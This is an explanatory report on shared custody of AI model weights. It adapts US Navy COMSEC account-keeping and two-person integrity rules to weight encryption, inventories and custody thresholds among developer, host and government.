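# COMSEC Custodianship and Two-Person Integrity as Models for Shared Custody of AI Weights

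## What it means to hold or copy model weights

An AI model's weights are numbers that training adjusts until the model's output is good. A language model turns text into numbers, runs them through a very long series of multiplications and additions with the weights as multipliers, and turns the result back into text. The weights are usually stored as a set of files. Anyone with a readable copy and enough hardware can run the model with ordinary software, whether or not the developer knows.

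Shared custody means arranging control over a model's weights file so that no one person or organisation can copy it alone. The problem is older than AI. The US government tracks its cryptographic keys through a system of accounts, as part of communications security (COMSEC). Each account has a person responsible for the material in it, whom older rules called the COMSEC custodian. For certain top-secret keys, the rules also forbid anyone to be alone with the material, a requirement called two-person integrity. Armed forces have similar rules for nuclear weapons, software companies deposit source code with escrow agents, and cryptographers can divide a secret among several holders. How much of this carries over to weights depends on the properties of the file, beginning with its size.

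### The file

A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one trillion bytes, or one terabyte (TB). Developers choose how precisely to store each weight, so the same model takes up 2 TB at two bytes per weight and 0.5 TB at half a byte. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI has published the weights of its model Kimi K3, which number 2.8 trillion according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. At one byte each, they would take up 2.8 TB, which fits on a portable drive.

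*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND study by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, treats the large size of model weights as an advantage for the defender, because a transfer of terabytes is easier to notice or block than a small one. The size of this advantage depends on the speed of the outgoing connection. At one gigabit per second, one terabyte (eight trillion bits) takes a little over two hours to send. If the owner caps the connection at one megabit per second, the same transfer takes about 93 days. The study includes physical bandwidth limits among its proposed longer-term measures, though a limit would not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive.

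The file is worth stealing because it lets the thief skip the training. The RAND study cites estimates that training cost $78 million for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Once the weights exist, generating a thousand tokens (roughly 750 words) costs less than half a cent. The thief would also need the model's architecture, which determines how the weights fit together, but might be able to infer it from the weights. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), which covers models whose developers publish the weights, notes that running the largest ones takes substantial computing power and expertise, so the risk comes mostly from well-resourced actors. The same should be true of a stolen model of that size.

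### Storage, transit and use

The weights file spends most of its life in storage on the developer's disks and backups, or in transit to the data centres that will run it. Encryption works well in both cases because nobody needs to read the weights at those times. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide to security controls, recommends encrypting weights in hardware, both at rest and in transit.

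Weights are harder to protect in use than in storage. Before a server can answer questions, it must decrypt the file and load the weights into its processors' memory, because the processors cannot run the model on weights under ordinary encryption. The software splits a one-terabyte model across at least five chips with 200 gigabytes of memory each, and in practice more, because the chips also need memory for the data they are processing. A busy service runs many such groups of chips at once, each with a full copy of the weights. So as long as the model is answering questions, readable weights exist in a data centre, and someone with enough control over the machines could extract them. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by having the chip itself block the machine's operator from reading the weights.

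Very few people need to read the weights to use the model. Nevo and colleagues emphasize that a developer can therefore put the weights behind an interface that takes in prompts, returns answers, and resists bulk copying. They also advise keeping all copies on a limited number of monitored systems and giving fewer people access.

### Copying leaves nothing missing

Copying model weights leaves the original unchanged, so a count of the developer's own copies will not reveal the copying the way an armoury inventory reveals a missing rifle. Any evidence will be in records of the act, such as logs of file reads, network traffic and key requests. An insider who controls the logs may be able to alter them.

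The owner also cannot get a copy back. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists several properties of models that anyone may download, including that the developer cannot withdraw access or monitor use and that holders can pass the weights on unseen. The paper is about deliberate release, but these properties come from having the file, however the holder got it. Recovery and punishment do much less to protect weights than to protect physical objects, so a custody rule for weights has to work before the copy exists.

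### Data keys, wrapping keys and hardware security modules

Encryption reduces what must be kept secret from a terabyte of weights to a short key. The usual method has two layers. A computer generates a random data key D, typically 256 bits (32 bytes) long, and encrypts the weights W with it. It then encrypts D under a wrapping key K, stores the wrapped data key beside the encrypted weights, and erases the readable copy of D. The disk now holds E_D(W) and E_K(D), where E_D(W) means "W encrypted under D", and neither can be decrypted without K.

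The wrapping key is kept in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that generates and uses keys internally, so they never have to leave it. To start the model, a server sends the HSM its credentials and the wrapped data key. The HSM checks the credentials against its access rules, unwraps the data key and returns it, and the server decrypts the weights. The two layers let the owner change the wrapping key without re-encrypting a terabyte of weights, and put the access rules for every encrypted copy in one place. If the owner destroys the wrapping key, all those copies become useless, unless someone has kept a data key or a readable copy of the weights.

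That proviso matters a great deal for custody because the HSM protects K, but D, and then the weights, end up outside it in readable form. Anyone who can make an approved request, or take over a server that makes them, gets a usable copy of the weights without touching the wrapping key. Nevo and colleagues therefore suggested hardware that would hold the weights as an HSM holds keys and release only the model's answers. This is much harder to build than an HSM, since a key is 32 bytes and the weights fill several of the most powerful chips on the market. This work remained to be done two years later, when the industry and government experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked a tamper-proof weight module eighth in importance among the field's priorities and confidential computing fourth.

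### Developer, host and government customer

The hardest case for shared custody has three organisations in it. A developer's model runs on a cloud host's machines for a government customer.

The developer trains the model, keeps the master copy, writes the software that serves it and normally decides who may request the keys. It has physical control only at its own premises. The host controls the building, the servers and the network, employs the people who can open a rack, and runs the low-level software underneath the developer's programs. It often also operates the HSMs that hold the developer's wrapping key. Without special protection, an administrator at the host with enough privileges can read the memory of a running server, even if the contract forbids it.

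The government customer controls its own network, its staff's accounts and the prompts they send. In an ordinary deployment, it has no control over the weights. In a classified deployment, it may have a lot, because it may provide the building, guard the door, vet everyone who enters and cut the outside connections. It can then lock the developer out of the developer's own model, and its staff are in the room with the machines. These arrangements vary by contract, so one has to determine who can access what in each deployment.

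### Holding, using and acting in pairs

Custody of an item means responsibility for it and control over it, which is different from owning it or being allowed to use it. A host that stores an encrypted disk of model weights for a developer has custody of the disk, but it does not own the weights and may not be allowed to prompt the model. An analyst at a government agency who prompts the model but never handles the weight file has permission to use the model without custody of the weights.

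Two-person control requires two authorised people for an act, each able to notice if the other does something wrong. For example, when two technicians replace a failed drive in a server room, one does the work while the other watches and knows enough to see that the right drive goes into the shredder. A second technician who could not tell the drives apart would meet the requirement for two people but add little protection.

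Dual authorization is the software version of two-person integrity. For example, when an engineer asks to export the weights to a new data centre, the system holds the command until a colleague, who may be in another country, approves it. But the system can carry out the command without that approval, and only its rules make it wait, so an administrator who can rewrite those rules may not need anyone's approval.

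Split knowledge divides the secret itself, so that each holder's part reveals nothing useful about the whole. For example, if the key is the four bits 1011, one holder might get four random bits, 0110, and the other would get 1101, which has a 1 wherever the key and the random bits differ. Comparing the two parts in the same way recovers the key, but either part alone leaves all sixteen possible keys equally likely. Cutting the key in half, with 10 for one holder and 11 for the other, would be less secure because each holder would have only four possibilities left to try. Split knowledge is still vulnerable when the holders combine their parts, because the machine they use then has the whole key.

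### How many to copy, how many to stop

Such arrangements can be compared by their copy threshold, the smallest number of parties who can together obtain a usable copy, and their stop threshold, the smallest number whose refusal or loss can prevent authorised use. An owner wants both to be high. If any k of n holders can release a key, the copy threshold is k and the stop threshold is n − k + 1, since that many refusals leave only k − 1 willing holders. The two add up to n + 1, so for a fixed number of holders, raising one lowers the other. If there are two holders and both must agree, copying takes two people, but one refusal or lost credential prevents authorised use. If any two of three holders can release the key, both thresholds are two.

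"Parties" can mean people or organisations, and the answers depend on which is meant. The table applies only if everyone involved already has access to the encrypted file and can get a usable copy only with the key.

| Who releases the key | People needed to copy | Organisations needed to copy | People who can stop use | Organisations that can stop use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One administrator at the developer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
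| Two named employees of the developer, together | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One officer at the developer and one at the host, each with a part of the key | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| The same two parts, each needing any two of three officers at its organisation | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Requiring two named employees of the developer to act together prevents a single person from copying the weights, but not a single organisation, because the developer can instruct both employees. Conversely, if the developer and the host each hold part of the key but the same contractor administers both key systems, neither organisation can copy the weights on its own authority, but the contractor can. A government worried about a rogue employee therefore needs different rules from one worried about the developer's management.

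That table depends heavily on the assumption about the key. The real copy threshold is the lowest across all routes to the weights, so if one administrator at the host can read a running server's memory, the threshold is one in every row. The stop threshold also depends on whether the server is already running. Withholding a key prevents the next start, but a server that has already loaded the weights will keep answering requests until someone shuts it down. A sole host can shut it down at any time without the key-holders' agreement.

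### Attackers and the public record

The number of people a rule should require depends partly on who might try to get around it. Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts and defined five security levels, each meant to withstand a more capable class of attacker. Level 1 is for an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000. Level 2 is for a capable professional with several weeks and up to $10,000. Level 3 is for ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million, and also for insiders, who have less money and skill but already have access. Level 4 is for the routine operations of leading state agencies, and Level 5 is for the top-priority operations of the most capable ones. Nevo and colleagues found about 38 distinct ways to attack weights, roughly a dozen of which are probably feasible only for states. In 2024 they judged that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected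 model against the strongest attackers.

Few cases of stolen or leaked weights are publicly known. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, though it noted other breaches at AI companies and uneven security among them. Nevo and colleagues know of one leading model, or perhaps two, that leaked and could not be recovered; they cite Meta's language model in 2023 and one of Mistral's in early 2024. Meta had given its weights to approved researchers before they appeared online, and Mistral blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Neither leak required a break-in, because the developer had already let the weights leave its custody.

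Several incidents in 2026 resembled weight theft, but none was clearly a case of it. In April, Fortune (2026) reported unauthorised access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which means someone used the model without permission but need not have involved the weight file. In May, according to OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026), hackers took 450 repositories of source code and training data from Mistral, which said its core systems were unaffected. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reported that in September US agencies accused six China-based firms of large-scale distillation, which means training their own models on the answers of American ones. Distillation copies some of a model's abilities by querying it, so no custody rule for the weight file would prevent it.

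The closest case is Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for other businesses. On 6 October 2026 it discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials. According to David's *Fireworks AI Breach* (2026), the company first said it had no evidence of access to customers' models. On 9 November, after an outside investigation, it said the attacker had reached secrets, datasets and incomplete model weights for a limited set of accounts. Another intrusion, on 24 October, came through a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' development machines. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that it involved tens of thousands of files, some with customer data. There is no report that a frontier developer's weights were among them, and incomplete weights may not run. Still, a company that was already looking for damage took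 a month to find that an intruder had reached weights. Because detection can take that long, the lack of confirmed thefts is only weak evidence that none has happened.

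## How a COMSEC account keeps track of cryptographic keys

Fireworks AI took a month to learn that an intruder had reached its customers' weights. The US government tries to notice the loss of a cryptographic key much sooner. A ship, a base or a contractor's plant may have a COMSEC account, and the government charges keys to the account's number much as a library charges books to a reader's card. One person is responsible for each account, but a separate office also keeps its own record of who holds what, so the government does not rely on that person alone.

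The national policy behind the system dates from January 1981. CNSS's *National Policy for Safeguarding and Control of COMSEC Materials*, from the Committee on National Security Systems, renumbered it without significant changes. STIG Viewer's *COMSEC Account Management* (2026), a checklist for military security inspections, still cites the policy, along with a manual from the National Security Agency (NSA). The Department of Defense's *DoDI 8523.01* (2021) lists a classified-network address for the NSA manual, so the details below come from the U.S. Navy's *Electronic Key Management System (EKMS) Policy and Procedures* (2017), which also binds the Marine Corps and the Coast Guard. Some of its deadlines may have changed since. Some accounts use a newer system, but the U.S. Navy's *COMSEC Management for Commanding Officers Handbook* calls both kinds COMSEC accounts.

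### Production, shipment and receipt

Suppose a group of ships needs a key to encrypt next month's radio traffic. The NSA produces most such keys, and a CNSS instruction requires keys for national security systems to come from the NSA or a source the NSA has approved. The key may be electronic or a punched tape in a sealed canister. This example uses tape because it makes the steps easier to picture, although the Navy was phasing it out in 2017. Each tape has a short title, an edition and usually a serial number, such as USKAT D 2333, edition BC, number 18.

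The controlling authority, which is the command in charge of the radio network, decides when the key takes effect, when to replace it, and whether one account may transfer it to another. The agency that produces the key assigns it an accounting legend code, which determines how closely the records must track it. The main record-keeper is the central office of record, which is outside the account and keeps its own database of what every account holds.

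| Code | Form | What the records follow | Who keeps the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Physical | Each item by serial number, from production to destruction | Central office of record |
| 2 | Physical | The quantity, from production to destruction | Central office of record |
| 4 | Physical | The quantity, after the first receipt | The account |
| 6 | Electronic | The key, from production to destruction | Central office of record |
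| 7 | Electronic | The key, from production to destruction | The facility that generated it |

A key's classification determines how it is stored and who can access it. The code determines only how it is accounted for and doesn't depend on classification, so even an unclassified item can have code 1. The same separation would suit AI weights. A small model's weights might need little protection from being read, but the developer might still need to track every copy, for example if it has promised a customer to delete them all.

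To ship the tape, the sender lists it on a Standard Form 153 (SF-153), which accounts use to record almost everything that happens to a key. The sender puts one copy in the package and transmits another to the recipient and the central office. The recipient's account manager or alternate opens the package with a second person. They check the wrappers for tampering, compare the contents with the form and lock the tape away. The manager then has three business days to send a receipt to the sender and the central office. The sender remains responsible for the tape until the receipt arrives.

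If no receipt comes, the sender asks about the shipment 30, 40 and 50 days after sending it, and reports an incident if there is still no answer 60 days after the first inquiry. A lost package could therefore go unreported for three months. Weights sent over a fast network arrive within hours, so a developer could require a receipt the same day and start an investigation the next day if none has come.

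The commanding officer appoints the manager and the alternate in writing. The alternate shares the responsibility equally and stands in for the manager, so the account keeps running when one of them is ill. If the manager will be away for more than 60 days, the command must appoint a new manager. Either person can reach most keys alone, so for those keys the copy threshold is one and the stop threshold is two. Two-person rules raise the copy threshold only for certain top-secret keys. An account makes people answerable for keys, which may deter copying but does not by itself prevent it.

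### Issue and inventory

The radio operators who will use the key belong to what the Navy calls a local element. Before handing over the tape, the manager checks that they have the right clearance, written authorisation and a signed certificate of access to cryptographic information. One recipient then signs an SF-153 as a hand receipt, or two if the key is top secret. The manager may sign as a recipient only if he or she also belongs to the local element. This rule makes it harder for a manager to record a key as issued while keeping it.

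The manager may not normally issue a key more than 30 days before the month in which it takes effect. The manager may issue encrypted keys earlier if the controlling authority agrees, but must withhold the key that decrypts them until shortly before use. An AI developer could follow the same rule by sending a terabyte of encrypted weights to a new data centre weeks ahead, over a slow connection if necessary, and letting the site use the wrapping key only on the day the service starts.

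Twice a year, the central office prompts each account to take an inventory. The manager or the alternate checks the physical items with a witness, and they must see each item's short title, edition and any serial number. When a new manager takes over, the old one conducts the inventory and the new one witnesses it. The old manager stays responsible until the central office has reconciled the inventory. Radio rooms that operate around the clock take an inventory at every change of watch.

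The account also sends the central office a list of its holdings every month, and the office's computer sends back any differences. An item is "short" if the office has it on record and the account does not, and "excess" in the opposite case. The manager has five working days to resolve the differences. The comparison is useful because the manager controls only one of the two databases. If someone sold a tape and deleted it from the account's records, it would still be in the central office's records and would show up as short. To cover that up, they would need a false destruction report, which requires a second signature or a forgery.

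The inventory is much weaker for electronic keys. The manager looks through the list in the accounting software and needs a witness only when a new manager takes over. This confirms that the software still lists the keys, but not whether anyone has copied them. An inventory of weights should at least include reading the files themselves.

### Replacement, destruction and incident reports

The ships' key expires on a date the controlling authority set in advance. A monthly edition, for example, expires on the first day of the following month. The operators then normally have 12 hours to destroy an issued key. The manager may keep unissued tapes for the regular end-of-month destruction, up to five days into the next month. The deadlines are short because an enemy who recorded the ships' traffic could still decrypt it with the old key.

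Two people destroy the tape. One reads out the short title, edition, serial number and segment number, and the witness checks them against the destruction record. They then swap roles and repeat the check. Both must watch the destruction and may sign the record only afterwards. Dropping the tape into a burn bag does not count as destruction. The account reports the destruction of centrally tracked keys to the central office at least once a month.

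A manager may delete an electronic key from the accounting system without a witness, because the software records who did it. The U.S. Navy manual warns that if the system fails and the manager restores it from a backup tape, keys destroyed since that backup reappear, and the manager must destroy them again. Weights have the same problem on a larger scale, because data centres routinely keep snapshots of their disks. A site that deletes its copy of the weights should also destroy that copy's data key and any backups of the key, so that a restored file is useless.

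An account must report a missing key within 24 hours if the key is in effect or due to take effect within 15 days. The same deadline applies to theft, suspected espionage and unauthorised copying. Otherwise the account has 48 or 72 hours, depending on the case. If a required record of transfer or destruction is missing, the account must treat the item as lost, even if everyone believes it was destroyed. The controlling authority has ten working days to assess the report and can order an emergency replacement. Commands should not punish anyone for reporting an incident unless that person caused it through wilful or gross neglect.

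Most of this would carry over to weights without much change, except emergency key replacement, which has no equivalent. A site that cannot account for a disk should presume that a copy has leaked, and an engineer who left a copy in the wrong folder should be able to admit it safely.

### Accounts at private companies

Companies can also have COMSEC accounts, under rules in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 117.21 COMSEC* (2022), usually cited as 32 CFR 117.21. The part of the regulations containing this section was still in force in July 2026, according to the eCFR's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)*.

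When a contract involves centrally tracked COMSEC material, the contracting officer tells the company that it needs an account. The company picks US citizens from its staff as account manager and alternate, and sends their names to the agency that oversees its handling of classified information. That agency forwards their names and that of the company's facility security officer to the central office of record, and confirms that all three are cleared and briefed. The central office opens the account only after this confirmation.

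All three need a final clearance at the level of the material the account will hold. A manager or alternate who will have access to top-secret keys in operational use needs a final top-secret clearance based on a current investigation. An interim top-secret clearance is enough only for secret and confidential material. One person may manage two accounts only if each central office involved agrees.

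Employees with access to classified cryptographic information sign a certificate when they get access and another within 90 days of no longer needing it. Some agencies may also require them to agree to a possible polygraph test. A contractor needs the government's written approval before giving a subcontractor classified COMSEC information, and a government representative tells the contractor when to destroy the material. The Department of Defense's security agency also includes COMSEC accounts in its reviews of contractors, in coordination with the NSA's central office.

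A company can therefore hold the government's keys for years without having the final say over who sees them or when to destroy them. With AI weights, the developer is the owner and the government may be the one storing them. Under the same rules, the developer would approve each custodian at the government site and order the destruction of the copy. An agency with a classified network may well refuse to give a private company either power, so the contract would have to specify who holds each one.

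### A register for one model

A similar system for weights needs someone in each role. The developer's training team produces the model, as the NSA produces keys. A senior person at the developer acts as controlling authority and decides which sites may hold it. Each site names a manager and an alternate. The central office must keep its database where the site managers and their system administrators cannot edit it. The developer's own audit department could serve as the central office if the concern is a rogue employee, but the office has to be outside the company if the concern is the developer's management.

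The register also needs a way to recognise each file. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short value, 32 bytes long for the common SHA-256, and changing a single bit of the file changes the value. Unencrypted copies of the same weights all have the same hash, so the hash cannot distinguish them. Electronic keys pose a similar problem, and the Navy gives serial numbers only to those that holders may move once and never copy. The developer can encrypt each copy of the weights with a different data key, which gives each encrypted file a different hash. If one of these files turns up where it should not be, its hash identifies the site it came from.

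In the example below, one model has a master copy, a backup, two inference sites (data centres that run the model for users) and a government site.

| Day | Copy | Event | Who signs | Hash check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (master) | Creation in the developer's vault | Developer's manager and a witness | First value on record |
| 1 | 2 (backup) | Creation from copy 1 | Developer's manager and a witness | First value on record |
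| 8 | 3 (inference site A) | Issue | Site A's manager | Match |
| 8 | 4 (inference site B) | Issue | Site B's manager | Match |
| 20 | 5 (government site) | Shipment | Developer's manager | First value on record |
| 20 | 5 | Receipt | Government's manager | Match |
| 61 | 3 | Disk fault, then destruction | Site A's manager and a witness | Mismatch |
| 62 | 6 (inference site A) | Issue, to replace copy 3 | Site A's manager | Match |
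| 180 | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 | Inventory | Each site's manager and a witness | All match |
| 300 | 4 | Closure of site B, destruction of file and data key | Site B's manager and a witness | Match just before destruction |

After day 300, the register lists four copies: the master, the backup, the replacement at site A and the government's. The replacement has a new number because reusing the old one would make it unclear which file the witnesses destroyed on day 61.

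Sites could inventory weights far more often than the Navy inventories its keys. At two gigabytes per second, hashing a one-terabyte file takes a little over eight minutes, so a site could do it every night. A dishonest site could save the correct hash, delete or move the file, and keep sending the saved hash. To prevent this, the central office can send a new random number each time and ask for the hash of that number followed by the file. The developer would calculate a stock of random numbers and their matching hashes before shipping the copy, so the office would never need the weights.

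### Copies an inventory cannot find

If an engineer at site B copied the readable weights from a running server onto a drive on day 90 and took the drive home, the inventory on day 180 would still find five copies with matching hashes. Every entry in the register would be correct, but the register would omit the engineer's sixth copy.

Inventories of paper keys can also miss copying, since anyone can photograph a tape. The Navy's main defence is a canister that hides the tape, so a person has to pull out a segment to read it, which leaves a physical trace that an inventory can detect. If a segment is out early without a written explanation, the account must report an incident.

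For encrypted weights, the closest thing to a broken seal is an entry in the HSM's log showing that it unwrapped a data key. The central office could receive this log directly and compare it with the list of servers the site meant to start. If the site started 20 servers in a week and the HSM unwrapped the data key 21 times, someone has to explain the difference. This would catch an engineer who made an extra request for the key, but not one who waited for an ordinary start and then read the weights from that server's memory. Similarly, intact records would not show that an operator had photographed the tape on the day he was supposed to use it.

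Running servers also make it unclear what to count. The register has one entry for site A, but site A may have 20 groups of chips, each with the full weights in memory. When Navy operators load certain electronic keys into radio equipment, they report it, and the manager records it in the account. A developer could log each loading of weights in the same way, along with the time the server shut down and cleared its memory.

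The Navy's rule on copying keys would be a mistake for weights. A commanding officer may authorise copying a whole edition of most keys for use within the command, usually without reporting it to anyone outside. The command must still account for the copies locally, and unauthorised copying is an incident. This may be a reasonable concession to ships at sea when the keys will expire within weeks, but the same rule for weights would let a site manager make copies without the central office ever knowing. A better model is the Navy's treatment of nuclear command and control material, which nobody may reproduce.

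### How long stolen weights stay valuable

When a key is compromised, the controlling authority can replace it. The thief may still be able to read old traffic, but new traffic is safe once users stop using the compromised key. Regular replacement also limits the damage from thefts that no inventory detects. If someone steals a monthly key on the tenth, new traffic is exposed for only about three weeks, until the next edition takes effect.

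Stolen weights keep working whatever the developer does, even if it releases a better model. Replacing the wrapping key stops a thief who has the old wrapping key but has not yet taken the files, provided the developer also deletes every data key wrapped under the old key, including those in backups. But a thief who already has the encrypted weights, the wrapped data key and the old wrapping key can still decrypt the weights at any time.

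The advantage the weights give does decline. Once developers publish the weights of an equally capable model, as Moonshot AI did with Kimi K3, anyone can download that model instead, and the stolen copy is worth little more than the download. The thief's lead in months is r + g − a, where r is the time from the end of training to the model's release, g is the time from release until an open-weight model matches it, and a is the time from the end of training to the theft. The table uses two months for r and three different values for g, all assumed for illustration. Whoever sets a protection period should use the latest measured gap for g.

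| Gap g, in months | Lead after theft at the end of training | Lead after theft at release | Lead after theft three months after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 6 | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| 12 | 14 | 12 | 9 |

On these assumptions, the weights need the most protection before release, when the lead is longest. But researchers are still working with the model then and may want many people to have access. The table also suggests that a slow investigation lets a thief benefit more from the theft. If the gap is six months, a thief who steals the weights at release and goes unnoticed for a month has already had a sixth of the benefit.

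However, the gap depends on the task. An open-weight model may match a closed one at writing code but be well behind it at something more dangerous, perhaps because its developer removed that ability before publishing. A state that stole the closed model's weights to get that ability would keep its lead for longer than a general benchmark suggests. An attacker could also search the stolen copy for prompts that defeat its safeguards and use them on the public version for as long as that model is in service.

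The calculation does not apply to some copies. If a government has trained its copy further on classified documents, the weights may contain traces of those documents. Open-weight releases do not make those traces less secret, so that copy needs protection for as long as the documents do.

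## Two-person rules for cryptographic keys and nuclear weapons

For top-secret keys, the Navy adds two-person integrity (TPI) to the account rules. The armed forces and the Energy Department have similar rules for nuclear weapons. The second person watches for different things in each case because keys, unlike warheads, can be copied, which takes only seconds. Model weights have something in common with both keys and warheads.

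### Two combinations and two people

The US Navy's *EKMS-1E*, the 2017 key-management manual behind the account rules above, requires TPI in both storage and handling. In storage, the lock on the safe takes two combinations, A and B. Only the account manager and the alternates may know a combination, and none of them may know both. No one may set both combinations or test both after a change, since testing a combination means knowing it. The account changes a combination when a holder leaves, after any repair to the lock, and at least every two years. If one person learns both outside an emergency, the account must change both, take an inventory and report an incident.

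Once the safe is open, at least two authorised people must keep each other and the material in constant view. Each must be able to notice if the other departs from procedure. The second person doesn't have to know a combination, and anyone with the right clearance and access to the material can fill the role.

Suppose a safe needs two combinations, A and B, each known to a separate group of people. One person from each group can open the safe together, so the copy threshold is two regardless of group size. To keep the safe shut, everyone in one group must refuse or be absent, so the stop threshold is the size of the smaller group. With three people in each group, the copy threshold is two and the stop threshold is three. A lock that any two of the same six people could open would be harder to block, since five would have to refuse, but 15 different pairs could open it instead of nine. If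 a developer's staff held A and a cloud host's staff held B, no two employees of the same company could open the safe together.

The Navy also keeps a sealed record of every combination in a separate container for emergencies. The holders wrap each record in foil and seal it in an envelope that shows tampering, and someone inspects the envelopes at least monthly. But the A and B envelopes may be kept behind a single lock, and one person may handle them. Someone who can open that container could therefore get both combinations alone, and a month might pass before anyone noticed the torn envelopes. A developer should keep the two sets of recovery credentials in different places, with different people in charge of each.

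In an emergency, the commanding officer can order staff to open any container. At least two people must be present. Those responsible for the container must immediately take a complete inventory and then change the combinations as soon as possible. Since an inventory cannot reveal copying, a developer would also need to replace the wrapping key and check the HSM's log.

### Where a readable key can come out

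The Navy requires two people mainly where someone could get a top-secret key out unencrypted, not everywhere the key exists. One operator may generate a top-secret key on the account's key processor, but the processor will not output it unencrypted until a second person with top-secret privileges takes part. The Navy treats the key as unclassified while it is stored encrypted in the account's computer.

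Radio rooms follow much the same principle. Operators carry keys to their radios in fill devices, portable units that store a key and load it into other equipment. A fill device that holds an unencrypted top-secret key needs two people. So does an empty one near equipment from which someone could extract such a key, because they could use the device to copy it. A loaded device of a more modern type does not need two-person storage if staff keep the token that unlocks it in a separate approved container. Equipment needs no second person if it does not allow extraction or if its key port is behind two locks.

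Some equipment can receive new keys over the air. The sender encrypts each new key with a wrapping key, called a key-encryption key, that is already in the receiving equipment. The receiving station needs two people to load the key-encryption key but not to receive later deliveries, because nobody there extracts the new keys. An account that physically ships an encrypted key and its key-encryption key must send them in separate packages.

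The table sets these rules beside the nearest equivalents for weights.

| Situation under the Navy's rules | Two people? | Nearest equivalent for weights |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted key in the account's computer | No | Encrypted weights on a disk, with the wrapping key elsewhere |
| Generation of a key inside the key processor | No | A training run that saves its weights already encrypted |
| Output of a key in unencrypted form | Yes | Export of readable weights or of a readable data key |
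| Loading of a key-encryption key | Yes | Loading of a wrapping key into an HSM |
| Later delivery of keys encrypted under it | No | Shipment of encrypted weights to the same site |
| Equipment from which someone could extract the key | Yes | A running server whose memory an administrator can read |
| Equipment that does not allow extraction | No | A running server whose chips block such reading |
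| Empty fill device beside extractable key | Yes | Blank drive beside a server that holds readable weights |

For weights, this would mean requiring two people to load the wrapping key, to export any readable weights, and to do physical work on servers whose memory can be inspected, because readable material can get out at those points. A developer would not need two people present for access to disks of encrypted weights, as long as nobody with that access could also reach the wrapping key.

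Each time a server starts, the HSM returns a readable data key, so by the Navy's standard every start is an output and needs two people. That is feasible at a site that starts 20 servers a week. A large commercial service may add and remove servers automatically all day, and people who had to approve each start would probably soon stop checking what they approved. The alternative is to release the data key only to hardware that does not allow extraction. The second person is then unnecessary for the same reason as with the Navy's equipment, but only if the chip prevents the machine's operator from extracting the key.

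Treating an encrypted file as harmless is riskier for weights than for a radio key that is replaced monthly, because the weights may still be valuable if the wrapping key leaks a year later. Encrypted copies therefore belong in the register, even if one person may handle them alone.

### Locks, cameras and exemptions

Keeping two people in a room at all times is expensive because it takes 336 hours of work a week, or at least nine people on 40-hour weeks before allowing for leave. The US Navy therefore accepts several substitutes for keeping two people beside keyed equipment at all times. A command can put the equipment in a metal cage with two locks, bolt bars across the rack so that nobody can reach the key without removing them, or fit two locks to the door of the room. It can also have someone watch the equipment constantly on a video screen.

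A keypad lock on the door does not count, since it is meant only to control entry. The Navy also bans master keys for its approved padlocks. A data centre could unknowingly create the equivalent of a master key by giving a single administrator account rights over both approvers' systems.

These substitutes rely on equipment, while keeping colleagues in sight relies on people following the rules. *Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017), a history from Sandia National Laboratories, calls these engineered and human implementation. Engineered implementation has an advantage on a night shift, when one of two tired people may want to take a break. But a lock can't detect whether the person opening it is about to do something wrong, so the Navy still requires two people for loading or extracting an unencrypted top-secret key.

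The exemptions are broad. Marine tactical units, naval special forces, bomb-disposal teams and similar mobile units need no second person while in the field or on a tactical exercise. Communicators who deploy with an admiral away from headquarters are also exempt. An aircrew does not need a second person for the fill device while loading keys into the aircraft, and it may keep a loaded device in a container with one lock during flight. The Navy does not require TPI for keys classified secret or lower unless a local or higher command imposes it.

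Some of the exempt units may be among the most likely to lose a key to an enemy. The exemptions may still make sense, because a small team cannot always spare a second person and the controlling authority can replace a lost key, but there is no such remedy for lost weights. If a government wants to run a model on a ship or at a forward base that is hard to staff, it would do better to send a less capable model, or hardware that erases its keys when someone opens it, than to let one person guard a frontier model.

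Commands must report any loss of two-person integrity. This includes leaving an operator alone with an open safe for a few minutes, even if every key is still there, because the second person's absence may be the only sign that someone could have copied a key. A developer should adopt the same rule for weights and record every period in which one person could have reached a readable copy. If the model later turned up elsewhere, those records would at least narrow the search for the source of the leak.

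### The Walker ring and the reviews that followed

People often trace two-person rules for keys to the Walker spy ring. In May 1985 the FBI arrested John Walker, a retired Navy communications specialist, along with his brother, his son and a friend, Jerry Whitworth. According to the CIA's *Ultra and the Walker Case*, Walker sold US cryptographic material to the Soviet Union from at least 1967 until he retired from the Navy in 1976. The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's *HPSCI Report* (1987) says he supplied code cards and the plans of widely used code machines for 15 years. Whitworth supplied more, before and after Walker retired. The committee had no doubt that the Soviets read many classified messages about submarine movements and tactics.

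An inventory would not have revealed the copying. The FBI learned of Walker from his former wife, as Wilson and Marcus (1985) reported in *Navy Says Fleet Code Breached*. A second person in the room would have made copying much harder, though not necessarily impossible, because Walker and Whitworth both had access to cryptographic material and could have covered for each other if they had ever stood the same watch. Stephen Trott, an assistant attorney general, told Wilson and Marcus that a ring of this size was unusual, since spies usually work alone for fear that others would not approve.

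The documents from the time do not establish that the case led to the rule. The Pentagon's first measures, in June 1985, included a 10 percent cut in the number of people with clearances, then 4.3 million, and a panel to look for weaknesses. Navy Secretary John Lehman wanted random lie-detector tests. Wilson and Marcus do not mention a two-person rule for keys.

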